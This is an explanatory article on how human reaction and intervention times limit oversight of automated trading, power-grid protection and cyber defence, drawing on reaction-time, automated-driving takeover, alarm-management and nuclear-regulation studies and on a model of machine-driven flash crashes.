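# Human reaction time as a safety mechanism in automated trading, power grids and cyber defence

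## Where a person stands in an automated system

Automated systems buy and sell shares, disconnect damaged power lines and cut hacked computers off from office networks, often before anyone could notice a problem. People used to do much of this work or had to approve it. Their slowness gave some protection, because somebody had a few seconds to notice a bad order or a wrong command before it took effect.

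Automated trading systems now react far faster than people can. On Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, about ten firms answer price updates with an order in under 2,830 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) in the most active products, according to *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), published by the exchange's owner, Deutsche Börse. The exchange's own equipment accounts for at least 2,787 of those nanoseconds, so the firms themselves add about 40. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), 1,469 adults pressed a button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 without the delay of the monitor and mouse. About 75,000 of the Eurex responses, one after another, would fit into 213 milliseconds.

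Both figures are best cases. Some trading firms start sending an order before they have read the whole price update, then divert it to an invalid address if the rest of the message is uninteresting. Deutsche Börse calls this speculative triggering, and it means the fastest "reactions" are only partly decisions. The volunteers' task was also easy, because they knew what was coming, had one button and had nothing to decide. Someone who has to work out why a trading program is misbehaving, choose a remedy and get permission for it needs far longer than a fifth of a second.

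### The control loop and the person's position in it

In a control loop, a system senses something, decides what to do, acts, and feeds the result back into its next decision. A household thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the boiler on and reads the temperature again. One round of sensing, deciding and acting is called a decision cycle. Trading programs, intrusion detectors and protection relays go through the same cycle. A protection relay detects an electrical fault and orders the line disconnected without an operator.

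Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, sorts automated systems by what a person can do about them while they run. He was writing about weapons, but his three positions fit other machines just as well:

- Human in the loop: the system cannot act until a person approves the action.
- Human on the loop: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- Human out of the loop: the system acts and no person can intervene before the action takes effect.

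| Position | Trading | Power grid | Cyber defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Software holds an unusually large order until a trader releases it | Software proposes disconnecting a district to relieve an overloaded line, and an operator gives the order | A detection tool suggests isolating a server and waits for an analyst to agree |
| On the loop | A program sells a large block of shares over an afternoon while a trader watches, ready to stop it | Software adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds while an operator watches and can suspend it | Software isolates suspicious laptops one by one while an analyst watches and can stop it |
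| Out of the loop | A program withdraws an outdated price within microseconds | A protection relay detects a short circuit and has the line disconnected | A filter discards a malicious file before it reaches any computer |

A person's position depends on the action, so a grid control room can have all three positions in the same minute. A supervisor who is officially on the loop is actually out of it whenever an action takes effect before he or she can stop it. Scharre gives the example of a steering wheel in a self-driving car. It might let an attentive driver in a slow car prevent a death, but it gives an inattentive driver at highway speed in dense traffic only the illusion of control.

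For Scharre, safety depends on how much harm a failing system can do before somebody corrects it. That harm depends on how hazardous the task is and how much time passes between failure and correction. Suppose a trading program sends a thousand faulty orders a second. If a trader on the loop needs 30 seconds to notice and stop it, 30,000 orders go out. If nobody can intervene, the orders continue until the program hits some limit or the firm runs out of money. If a trader has to approve each order, there might be only one bad order, but the program can no longer send a thousand a second. Scharre adds that identical copies of a system share the same flaw, so the estimate of harm has to include every copy running at the time.

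Writers use these terms differently. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) define a person on the loop as someone who controls only the planning, and a person who can start or stop the automation as in the loop. By their definition, the trader with a hand on the stop button is in the loop, one row higher in the table.

### Three meanings of "circuit breaker"

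In electrical engineering, a circuit breaker is a switch strong enough to interrupt the large current that flows in a short circuit. On a high-voltage line, a relay monitors the current and trips the breaker when it detects a fault. The breaker then disconnects the damaged section so that the rest of the grid stays live.

Financial markets borrowed the term "circuit breaker" for an automatic pause in trading set off by a price move. US regulators pursued such pauses after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% in minutes. Scharre reports that rapid price drops trigger a handful of pauses on an average day, and that exchanges had more than 1,000 on one day in August 2015. The analogy with electricity is loose because an electrical breaker isolates the fault, whereas a market pause stops everyone who trades the share, including those whose programs work perfectly.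 The main use of a market pause is to give people time to see what is happening. "Trading halt" is a clearer name, and it reserves "circuit breaker" for the electrical device.

People also use "circuit breaker" figuratively for an operator who steps in to stop a runaway process. The metaphor is misleading because a person is slow and might refuse, whereas a real circuit breaker opens within about a tenth of a second of every signal from its relay, whether or not opening is wise. The possibility of refusal is a large part of the reason for wanting a person there.

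### What the operator supplied

An operator in the loop slowed the system down, judged its actions independently and could be held accountable. Because all three came from one person, it was easy to treat them as a single thing called human control.

If someone has to press a key before each new action, errors can't accumulate faster than that person can press it, and this takes no skill. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) examines why lawmakers put people into automated decisions. One role it identifies is "friction", where a person slows the system down because speed itself does the harm. Delay can help even when judgement has failed. Scharre discusses the American Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft, an F-18 and a Tornado, with people in the loop both times. The crews made the wrong decision in both cases, but they quickly regained control,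 and neither mistake led to a series of others.

Independent judgement is a second opinion from someone who doesn't share the machine's blind spots. Crootof and colleagues point out that people can bend a rule, use a fact the program has no input for, and cope with things they have never met. A driver who has never seen a kangaroo will still steer around one. Programs are faster and more consistent and never get bored, but they do badly on rare cases. The standard example of judgement under time pressure is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 correctly treated a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. Scharre thinks an automatic system in Petrov's place would have done whatever it had been programmed to do.

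In a market, it also matters how independently the participants act. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, review research showing that high-frequency trading programs react to the same public information in similar ways, so their actions are more correlated than those of human traders. Human traders also herd, especially when frightened, but replacing many of them with programs can reduce disagreement in the market even if the number of participants does not fall.

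Answerability means that someone had the power to refuse and has to explain afterwards why they didn't. Courts and employers know how to question a person and find the error in their reasoning, though Crootof and colleagues concede that some of the reasons people give are rationalisations. The power to refuse also has to be real. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and that blaming the person in those cases is scapegoating.

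### Replacing one function without the others

Delay, judgement and accountability come from different features of the operator, so a machine can provide one without the others. A trading halt provides delay but no judgement, because it triggers at its threshold whether the price fell because of a software error or because the company is bankrupt. A program that checks each order against a size limit provides a little judgement but almost no delay, and only the person who chose the limit is accountable for it.

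A person can also stay in the system without exercising any judgement. An opinion writer in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes reviewers who have to approve a machine's output faster than they can check it, so they sign off anyway. The approval step still causes a delay and gives the organisation someone to name in an incident report, but the output is the same as it would have been without the reviewers. The writer's best example involves no artificial intelligence. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain American government cloud systems, and hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the escorts often didn't understand what they were entering. This is one case, taken second-hand from an opinion piece, but it shows how someone can satisfy an approval rule without judging what they approve.

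Scharre divides the operator's work slightly differently. The operator may be any or all of three things: essential to carrying out the task, a moral agent who decides whether it ought to be done, and a fail-safe who stops it when it goes wrong. In April 1999 an American aircrew over Serbia filled all three roles while steering a missile towards a suspected radar, using the camera in its nose. Twelve seconds from impact the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple, and three seconds from impact they turned the missile into a field. Satellite guidance could have steered the missile and left the crew the other two roles, provided they could still see the target and abort. Airliners already work roughly like this, with automation doing most of the flying and pilots there in case it fails.

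Scharre expects the first role to be the easiest to automate and the other two to be much harder. But automating the first can leave a person less able to perform the others. The aircrew had about nine seconds to recognise a church, and a faster weapon might have left them only one second. Crootof and colleagues warn that a mixed system can combine the weaknesses of both, with the person slowing the machine and the machine moving too fast for the person to think. People who only watch may also lose the skill they would need to take over.

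### Why people left the loop

| Sector | Machine acts within | Trouble becomes serious within | A person intervenes within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Microseconds | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes |
| Power grids | Tens of milliseconds | Under a second (short circuit) to minutes (overload) | Minutes |
| Cyber defence | Milliseconds to seconds | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours |

Apart from the microsecond figures for trading, these numbers are rules of thumb, accurate to within a factor of about ten. Human reaction times are nearly the same in every sector, although machine speeds differ enormously. For safety, the important comparison is between the last two columns. They overlap in trading and cyber defence, so a person can sometimes act in time there, but nobody can react fast enough to a short circuit.

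In markets, competition pushed people out of trading. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, note that people still handled the large majority of financial transactions in the 1990s and early 2000s. The race they measured starts when a price moves on one exchange, which leaves offers on other exchanges out of date. Some firms rush to trade against the old offers, and the firms that made them rush to cancel. An exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so the firm whose message arrives first gets everything, even if all of them saw the price move at the same instant.

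Aquilina and colleagues studied races between trading firms using nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015, which include the failed attempts that ordinary market data leave out. The average large British share had 537 races a day, and these made up about 22% of trading volume. The winner most commonly beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds, a margin shorter than the reaction time itself. The average prize was about £2. A person is too slow to compete, and can't safely stay out either, because anyone who posts a price and is slow to withdraw it will lose money to someone faster.

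The data are old, but the race to trade first has continued. Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* covers a dispute over speculative triggering at Eurex, which led to a network change due on 20 April 2026. The race depends on market design. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a different design, such as frequent auctions that process orders in batches, would remove the reward for being first and cut the market's cost of liquidity (roughly, what investors pay to trade at once) by 17%.

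Grids have no such option because their limit is physical. A short circuit draws many times the normal current. It can wreck equipment and, within a fraction of a second, throw nearby generators out of step with the rest of the grid. A relay and breaker clear the fault in about a tenth of a second, before the average volunteer in the button-pressing test would have pressed the button. Automation did not take this task from operators, since a person could never have done it. Operators kept the slower work of rerouting power, ordering customers disconnected when supply runs short, and restoring service afterwards.

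In cyber defence, the attacker sets the pace. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that software can cut the time needed to observe and interpret an attack almost to nothing, but that the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. An attacker who has automated everything doesn't have that limit. As evidence, the article cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. The tracker's average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026. These figures are better evidence of how fast defenders must repair their software than of how fast someone must react to an intruder who is already inside.

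Defenders also can't pause an intrusion the way an exchange can halt every trader at once. Scharre observes that war has no arbiter to call "time out", and an intrusion has none either. Defenders can, to some extent, choose which actions to automate. The writer in The Cipher Brief, who wants more automation, still separates reversible actions from irreversible ones and contained effects from uncontained ones. If software wrongly isolates one employee's laptop, a technician can reconnect it the same morning. The case for waiting for an analyst is much stronger when an action affects a hospital's patient records.

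## How long a human intervention takes

Waiting for a person to approve or stop something is safe only if the wait is short enough. Reaction time is a poor guide to the length of the wait because the reflex is usually the smallest part of it. Intervention time runs from the start of a fault until a person's action takes effect, and it has six stages. The times below come from an invented example in which a firm's trading program starts sending faulty orders.

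| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Losses pass the level that sets off an alarm | 15 s |
| Noticing | A trader looks up from another screen and reads the alarm | 5 s |
| Diagnosis | The trader works out that the program is at fault and not the market | 60 s |
| Authorisation | The head of the desk agrees to shut the program down | 30 s |
| Action | The trader finds the right control and uses it | 5 s |
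| Effect | The exchange cancels the orders that are still open | 5 s |

The total is two minutes. The trader relies on reflexes only to turn towards the alarm and to click, and each takes a fraction of a second. Reflexes twice as fast would save perhaps 0.2 of the 120 seconds, while permission to press the button without asking would save 30. In other settings, detection can take up most of the time if an intruder is hiding, and the last stage can be long in a chemical plant because a large vessel cools slowly.

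### Reflexes, choices and recognition

Even a simple reaction involves detecting a signal and then moving. Woods and colleagues timed how fast their volunteers could tap a finger and subtracted this from the reaction times. Detecting the bull's-eye took about 131 milliseconds, and moving the finger took the rest. Older volunteers were slower by about half a millisecond per year of age, but they detected the target as quickly as the young ones. Other large studies found average reaction times between 233 and 397 milliseconds, which partly reflect delays added by ordinary computers.

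People can beat these times slightly when they are already moving. In *Effects of Aging on Postural Responses to Visual Perturbations During Fast Pointing*, young adults were pointing at a target when it jumped, and their fingers began to follow it after about 112 milliseconds. That is probably close to the fastest a person can respond to something they see.

Having to choose between responses takes longer. Psychologists describe the effect with Hick's law:

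T = T₀ + a · log₂ N

Here T is the average reaction time, N is the number of equally likely options, T₀ is the time taken by seeing and moving, and a is the time that each doubling of the options adds. If a were 150 milliseconds, going from 2 options to 16 would add 450 milliseconds. The evidence goes back to an 1885 experiment by the German philosopher Merkel, described in *Information Theory and Cognition*. People rested ten fingers on ten keys and lifted the finger that matched the numeral they saw, with Arabic numerals 1 to 5 for the right hand and Roman numerals I to V for the left. Hick's original formula used log(N + 1) because he counted "no signal" as one more possibility. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* prefers the version with T₀ because it accounts for delays unrelated to choosing.

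Practice can remove the effect. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, some researchers found that well-trained people respond equally fast however many options they have. This is a reason to drill operators. But Hick's law applies to people who already know every option and which signal goes with it. An operator facing an unfamiliar fault first has to work out what the options are.

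Recognising trouble takes longer than reacting to a light, even for an expert. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, say that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and that in many activities the fastest anyone can notice such a cue and physically react is about one second. They use these figures to interpret price data but did not measure them. Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, repeats the one-second figure and cites a 1995 book on chess players' thinking and a 2009 note on reaction times in vehicles. The 650-millisecond figure also describes an easy case, because the whole position is on the board and a grandmaster has seen thousands of checkmates.

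### Taking back the wheel

Some of the best measurements of how long people take to intervene come from studies of automated driving. Some automated cars drive themselves while the driver may be reading or watching a film. When the car meets something it can't handle, it sounds or displays a takeover request.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, about 13 times the reaction time in the button-pressing test. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they were probably taking their time. Takeover times therefore reflect how long people choose to take as well as how long they need. The average was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent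 situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent.

What the driver was doing and how the warning was delivered had some of the largest effects on takeover time. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds. In a handful of studies, drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster after a warning they could hear or feel than after one they could only see. Drivers were also a full second faster the second time they had to take over. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, another review, lists silent failures as a factor in takeover time. In a silent failure, the automation fails without warning, so the driver must also notice the failure.

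Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. People in an experiment also know that something is likely to happen, and they might react more slowly after months of uneventful watching. But the available road data show faster takeovers. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers and calculate an average of 1.14 seconds. They warn that simulator results may not apply on the road.

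A car that allows just enough time for the average driver to take over would give many others too little. Takeover times have a long tail of slow drivers, and in Zhang and colleagues' data, the conditions that slowed the average driver also made takeover times vary more between drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions are outliers in this distribution.

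Takeover time also ends too early to count as intervention time. Liang and colleagues define it as ending with the driver's first deliberate input, usually when the steering wheel has turned by more than two degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10%. The car may still be heading for the obstacle at that point, so they add a buffer for the manoeuvre itself. Across ten studies, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, so the driver's first response took less than a third of the recommended total.

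The six-second figure is rough, because most of those studies recommended the longest time they had tested. But one experiment compared buffers of three, four, five and six seconds, and four was the shortest that kept collisions within the experiment's limit. Drivers may also mistake a very long warning for a false alarm and ignore it.

### Minutes in the control room

A control-room operator has to infer the problem from instruments, whereas a driver can often see it and needs nobody's permission to brake. The equipment may also be slow to respond. For chemical plants and similar sites, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191 set targets for how many alarms one operator should receive. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects these targets. In steady running, each operator console should produce about one alarm every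 ten minutes, on the reasoning that an operator needs about ten minutes on average to evaluate the situation, correct it and see the reading begin to return to normal.

More than ten alarms in ten minutes is an alarm flood, which the guidance defines as a rate that an operator can't manage effectively. The target is to be in flood less than 1% of the time. In a poorly designed system, operators are likely to give up on the alarms and look for the cause some other way. Alarms can also back up at rates well below a flood. If each alarm takes ten minutes to handle and a new one arrives every five, then after an hour twelve alarms have come in and the operator has dealt with six. Later alarms wait longer and longer, even if the operator diagnoses each one as quickly as before.

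The ten-minute planning figure is for large process plants with a central control room, and the guidance tells other industries to adjust it. A grid control room or a team of security analysts may need quite different numbers. EEMUA has since published a fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

Operators can fail even when they have enough time to respond. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats an alarm and the operator's response to it as a single safety function. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* limits the basic version of this function to at most a tenfold reduction in the risk of a major accident, which means the alarm and operator together should be expected to fail at least once in every ten times the plant needs them. A company that wants to claim a larger reduction has to meet the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems.

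Nuclear engineers are more cautious and design plants to manage without operators at first. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for British nuclear inspectors, says that safety systems should start automatically for any fault that typically develops in less than 30 minutes. International guidance suggests that safety analysis should allow at least 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions out in the plant, where somebody has to get to the equipment.

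The half-hour is a deliberately conservative assumption. Operators could often act sooner, but the plant mustn't depend on their doing so. Regulators also start counting at different moments. ONR counts from when the operator becomes aware of the problem, while the Western European regulators' association counts from the event that caused it. Only the second count includes the time taken to detect the problem, which can be significant if the instruments are slow.

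American practice sets times for particular actions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up the question in 1978, when existing plants relied on operators to respond to certain upsets, according to its *Item B-17*. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) then produced a standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8. The first version, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), gives criteria for the minimum time a designer must allow before relying on an operator, and for deciding which actions must be automatic. The next edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), calculates separate intervals for diagnosis and the operator's action. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants validate and track these times.

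A case from the Salem nuclear plant shows how such calculations can go wrong. After certain accidents, operators at Salem's Unit 2 had to switch the emergency cooling from a storage tank to recirculated water. The procedure the NRC had approved involved more than ten manual steps. In 1996 the plant's owner changed it and shortened the time for some responses, assuming operators would have 11.3 minutes after a small leak.

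NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) explains why inspectors objected. The plant's simulator couldn't reproduce the worst case, in which a valve would fail to close by itself, so the crews had never shown that they could deal with it in time. The owner had also left no time for mistakes. The operators might have managed in 11.3 minutes, but nobody had good evidence of this.

### Comparing intervention time with time to harm

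A person can prevent the harm only if intervention time is shorter than time to harm. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* applies this test to alarms, where operators need enough time to carry out their response before the plant's condition escalates. ONR expects nuclear companies to work out both times. Engineers model the fault to find out how long the operator has, and analyse, simulate or observe the task to find out how long the operator needs.

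Averages can mislead here too. If operators take 100 seconds on average to intervene and faults take 120 seconds on average to cause harm, a slow operator or a fast fault can still mean that the intervention comes too late.

What a delay costs depends on how the harm grows. If it grows at a steady rate r, the loss after time t is

L(t) = r · t

A program that loses $1,000 a second has lost $120,000 after two minutes, and halving the intervention time halves the loss. But some harms feed on themselves. A falling price can force investors to sell, which pushes the price down further, and each computer that an intruder controls can help to attack the next one. If a loss starts at L₀ and doubles every d seconds, then after t seconds it is

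L(t) = L₀ · 2^(t/d)

Suppose that a loss starts at $1,000 and doubles every 10 seconds.

| Who or what stops it | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic limit | 0.1 s | $1,007 |
| An alert person with one button and nothing to work out | 2 s | $1,149 |
| A trader who diagnoses the fault quickly and acts alone | 60 s | $64,000 |
| The trader in the two-minute example above | 120 s | $4.1 million |

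The automatic limit saves only $142 compared with the alert person. Almost all the damage comes later, and the second minute costs 64 times as much as the first. If the trader in the last row didn't need permission, the loss would be $512,000 instead of $4.1 million. Reacting 0.2 seconds faster would reduce the loss by only 1.4%.

The same formula gives the time to harm. If M is the largest loss a firm can survive, the firm has d · log₂(M/L₀) seconds. A firm that can survive losing $1 million has about 100 seconds, and one that can survive losing $10 million has about 133, only 33 seconds more. With the steady loss of $1,000 a second, the second firm would have ten times as long as the first, nearly three hours instead of 17 minutes.

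Real losses don't keep doubling, because whatever feeds them runs out. The program reaches its credit limit, other traders start buying once the price is low enough, or the intruder runs out of vulnerable computers. A common way to describe this is the logistic curve, which starts out doubling and flattens towards a ceiling K:

L(t) = K / (1 + (K/L₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/d))

With a ceiling of $2 million, the loss in the example would be about $62,000 after one minute and $1.3 million after two. The one-minute loss is almost the same as under simple doubling, and the firm that can survive losing $1 million still fails within two minutes. The simple doubling formula is therefore good enough for the early part of a fault, but it overstates the loss when intervention comes very late.

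### When a late correction makes things worse

In these examples, a late action at least stops the loss. When a person keeps adjusting a system instead of shutting it down, a delay can make them overcorrect. For example, if a shower's hot water takes several seconds to arrive, someone who keeps turning the tap until the water feels warm will turn it too far, and then too far back. They are reacting to the water coming out of the shower without accounting for the water already in the pipe.

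Control engineers can calculate how much delay is too much. When an error rises and falls in a regular wave and a controller pushes against it, a delay makes each push arrive later in the wave. Engineers call this phase lag. Once the lag reaches half a cycle, or 180°, the push reinforces the error instead of opposing it. If the push is then as strong as the error, the swings never die out, and if it is stronger, they grow.

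Two numbers describe how close a control loop is to this point. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which the correction is exactly as strong as the error that caused it. The phase margin is how much extra lag the loop can take at that frequency before the total reaches 180°. A delay of τ seconds adds ω · τ radians of lag to a wave with a frequency of ω radians per second. The longest tolerable delay is therefore

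τ_max = phase margin / crossover frequency

with the phase margin in radians. For example, 45° is 0.785 radians. If the crossover frequency is 2 radians per second, which is one swing about every three seconds, the longest tolerable delay is 0.785 / 2, or about 0.39 seconds.

A person acting on pure reflex could barely keep such a loop stable. A grandmaster who needed 650 milliseconds to understand what was happening could not, and neither could a driver who took 2.72 seconds. With the same phase margin, the driver could control only a loop with a crossover frequency below 0.29 radians per second, or about one swing every 22 seconds. A slow controller therefore has to correct gently and leave brief disturbances alone. The formula assumes that the loop responds in proportion to the error and has a single crossover frequency. Markets and frightened people don't behave this way, so the formula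 is only a rough guide for them.

The formula doesn't apply to a single press of a stop button, because that is not a feedback loop. But a rushed person can still do harm with one action. Liang and colleagues note that drivers tend to overreact when they have very little time, which can put them in serious danger of a crash. In nuclear plants, international rules require designers to consider whether an operator could make an accident worse by misdiagnosing it or using the equipment wrongly. Under the British principles that ONR applies, operators can start a safety system but should not be able to override one that has acted correctly.

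## Whether a slow human step steadies a fast system

An operator's slowness usually lets harm grow, but it might also steady a fast system. The argument for this rests on three claims:

1. A human step limits how fast trouble can escalate.
2. The delay leaves time for new information to arrive.
3. People don't all act alike, so their mistakes partly cancel out.

Escalation and information depend on delay, and variety depends on independent judgement. Answerability plays no part here.

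To see how a human step limits escalation, suppose each round of selling in a market sets off another round 10% larger. If people place the orders and a round takes five seconds, 12 rounds fit in a minute and the selling roughly triples. If a round takes one second, the selling grows about 300-fold in a minute. With programs that take a tenth of a second per round, it grows that much in six seconds.

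A slow human step steadies a system only if the person is in the loop, meaning that each round waits for their decision. A trader who is on the loop, supervising while the system runs, doesn't slow it. The loop must also reinforce itself. In a loop that corrects errors, delay makes the swings worse, as when someone keeps turning a shower tap before the water has had time to change temperature. Markets contain both kinds of loop, because falling prices force some investors to sell and tempt others to buy. Slowing the sellers gives buyers time to arrive, but slowing the buyers lets the price fall further before they buy. A delay that applies to everyone could therefore help or harm.

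The value of waiting for information is easier to see. In a minute, a trader can ring a colleague or a company can deny a rumour. In a few hundredths of a second, a trading program can receive almost no new information except the latest prices, which other programs have just set.

The sociologist Charles Perrow described this lack of slack in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about disasters in nuclear plants, chemical works and other complex systems. He called a system tightly coupled if one step follows another so directly that nobody can pause the process, change its order or substitute for a missing part. A university is loosely coupled, because if a lecturer is ill, a colleague can give the lecture or the students can wait a week. In a tightly coupled system, people have little chance to improvise a safety margin during an emergency, so designers have to build one in beforehand. The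 human step in trading was a safety margin that nobody had designed, and it disappeared when programs took over the work.

In *Brave new world*, a review for the British government, Johnson and Zhao give several reasons why fast trading programs might resemble each other. A program that has to react within milliseconds can't do much calculation, which leaves fewer ways to write it. Programmers in the field have similar training, read the same trade magazines and go to the same conferences. Firms keep their methods secret, so nobody notices when several of them have had the same idea. People who trade by hand follow many more strategies, and they can override their software. Johnson and Zhao didn't measure any of this, but the research that Tsvetkova and colleagues reviewed, on how closely trading programs follow one another, also suggests that the programs behave alike.

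### Price moves too fast for people

If removing the human step makes markets less steady, the effect should show up in price moves that end before anyone can take part. Johnson and colleagues searched for such moves with Nanex, a company that records share prices to the millisecond. They counted a move as a mini flash crash if the price changed at least ten times in a row in the same direction, up or down, and moved by more than 0.8% in total, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 between January 2006 and February 2011, with rises about as common as falls.

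The preprint gives the rate as "more than one per trading day", which is true but greatly understates it. The period had about 1,280 trading days, so the market as a whole had 14 or 15 events a day. Johnson and Zhao put the rate at about ten, and Levine, Hale and Floridi (2017), in *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, at about a dozen. The events were spread over all the shares on several exchanges, so most shares went a long time without one.

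Some of these price moves were very large. On 4 November 2009, shares in the bond insurer Ambac fell 14% in 25 milliseconds, through 20 consecutive drops. The fall was only 22 cents, because the shares cost less than $2. On 1 October 2010, shares in the computer maker Super Micro rose 26%, or $2.75, also in 25 milliseconds.

Johnson and colleagues focused mainly on how the sizes were distributed. Price moves over days or months roughly follow a power law, at least among the larger moves, so doubling the size of a move makes it rarer by the same factor whatever the starting size. Mini flash crashes that lasted more than a second fitted this pattern well. As they included progressively shorter events, the fit broke down at around 950 milliseconds for rises and 650 for falls.

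The 650-millisecond figure is also the time that Johnson, Zhao and colleagues cite for a chess grandmaster to recognise checkmate. They infer that people still influence the longer events but not the shorter ones, leaving what they call an "all-machine phase". They suggest that people can influence shorter events when prices fall than when prices rise, because most investors own shares and so react to a fall as quickly as they can, but may feel no urgency about a rise. The peer-reviewed version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), keeps this interpretation.

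The match with human reaction times is suggestive, but the data record prices, not who traded. Part of the change could come from sample size. About ten times as many events lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasted 900 to 1,000, and a small sample is less likely to fail a test of fit. Johnson and Zhao did find other changes near the one-second mark, but one of them weakens the case that people have a calming effect. Events that lasted more than a second were less frequent than the very fast ones but larger on average, which Johnson and Zhao attribute to their having more time to grow.

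### A model of crowding

To explain the change, Johnson and colleagues use a model in which traders crowd into the same strategy by accident. Each of the N traders, who may be people or programs, can buy or sell at every tick of a clock. Their only information is whether the price rose or fell at each of the last m ticks. A strategy lists what to do after every possible history. With m = 2 there are four histories (two falls, a fall then a rise, a rise then a fall, and two rises), and one strategy would be to buy after two falls and sell otherwise.

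Each trader has a few randomly chosen strategies and keeps score of how well each would have done recently. At each tick, traders use their best strategy, or sit out if none has done well enough. Traders in the minority win, because someone who buys while most others are selling gets a good price. In Johnson and Zhao's example, a trader with 100 in cash orders a share advertised at 10 and gets it for 9 because sellers outnumber buyers. The trader then sells it for 10 and has 101.

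With four histories and two choices for each there are 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies, but many are near-copies that differ after only one history. The model counts only strategies that differ from each other after at least half of the histories. There are 2^(m+1) of these, or 8 when m = 2. The important quantity is the number of strategies per trader:

η = 2^(m+1) / N

When η is below 1, there are more traders than strategies, so some traders must share a strategy. With 101 traders and 8 strategies, η is 0.08 and each strategy has between 12 and 13 traders on average. Traders using the same strategy place the same order at the same tick without knowing about each other.

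Buyers and sellers are typically further out of balance when traders decide in groups than when they decide independently. If 100 traders each toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, the difference between the number of buyers and the number of sellers will typically be about √100 = 10 (the standard deviation). If the traders are instead in 10 groups of 10, and each group tosses one coin, every toss decides for 10 traders and the typical difference rises to 10 · √10, or about 32. The last column shows what happens with four times as many traders in the same number of groups.

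| How the traders decide | Typical imbalance, 100 traders | Typical imbalance, 400 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a coin | 10 | 20 |
| Ten equal groups each toss a coin | 32 | 126 |
| All follow one coin | 100 | 400 |

The imbalance grows in proportion to the number of traders, N, when they crowd, but only with √N when they act independently, so four times as many independent traders only double it. In the model, the price moves in proportion to the imbalance, so crowding also makes the price swing more.

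The model's traders are neither fully independent nor sorted into neat groups, but the result is similar. When η is below 1, the standard deviation of the price changes is at least

σ = N · √[(1 − 2^(−2(m+1))) / (3 · 2^(m+1))]

and at most √2 times as much. When η is above 1, it is approximately

σ = √N · √(1 − N / 2^(m+1))

For 101 traders and m = 2, the first formula gives between 20 and 29. If m is 12, there are 8,192 strategies, so few traders share one, and the second formula gives 10. With 404 traders, the first formula gives between 82 and 116 for the crowded market, and the second gives just under 20 for the uncrowded one.

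Crashes happen in the crowded version when a popular strategy is to sell after a run of falls. The crowd's selling extends the run, so the crowd sells again. As more traders use the strategy, it loses its advantage and the crowd breaks up. Prices can then rebound without outside help if another popular strategy is to buy after a run of rises.

Johnson and colleagues use the crowded version of the model for the very fast market and the uncrowded version for the slower market that includes people. They reason that m is small for fast programs, which have no time to look at much history, and that people bring many strategies. But this is an assumption built into the model, so running the model can't test it. Johnson and Zhao accept that reproducing the pattern in the data doesn't prove the model correct.

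The model also has no reaction times, since every trader acts on the same tick. It therefore supports the claim about variety but doesn't test the claims about delay. According to Johnson and colleagues, adding traders with random strategies would shrink the extreme moves by a factor of up to √2, and adding traders whose strategies oppose the popular ones would shrink them about tenfold. Those traders could be programs, so the variety doesn't have to come from people.

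### People and programs in the same market

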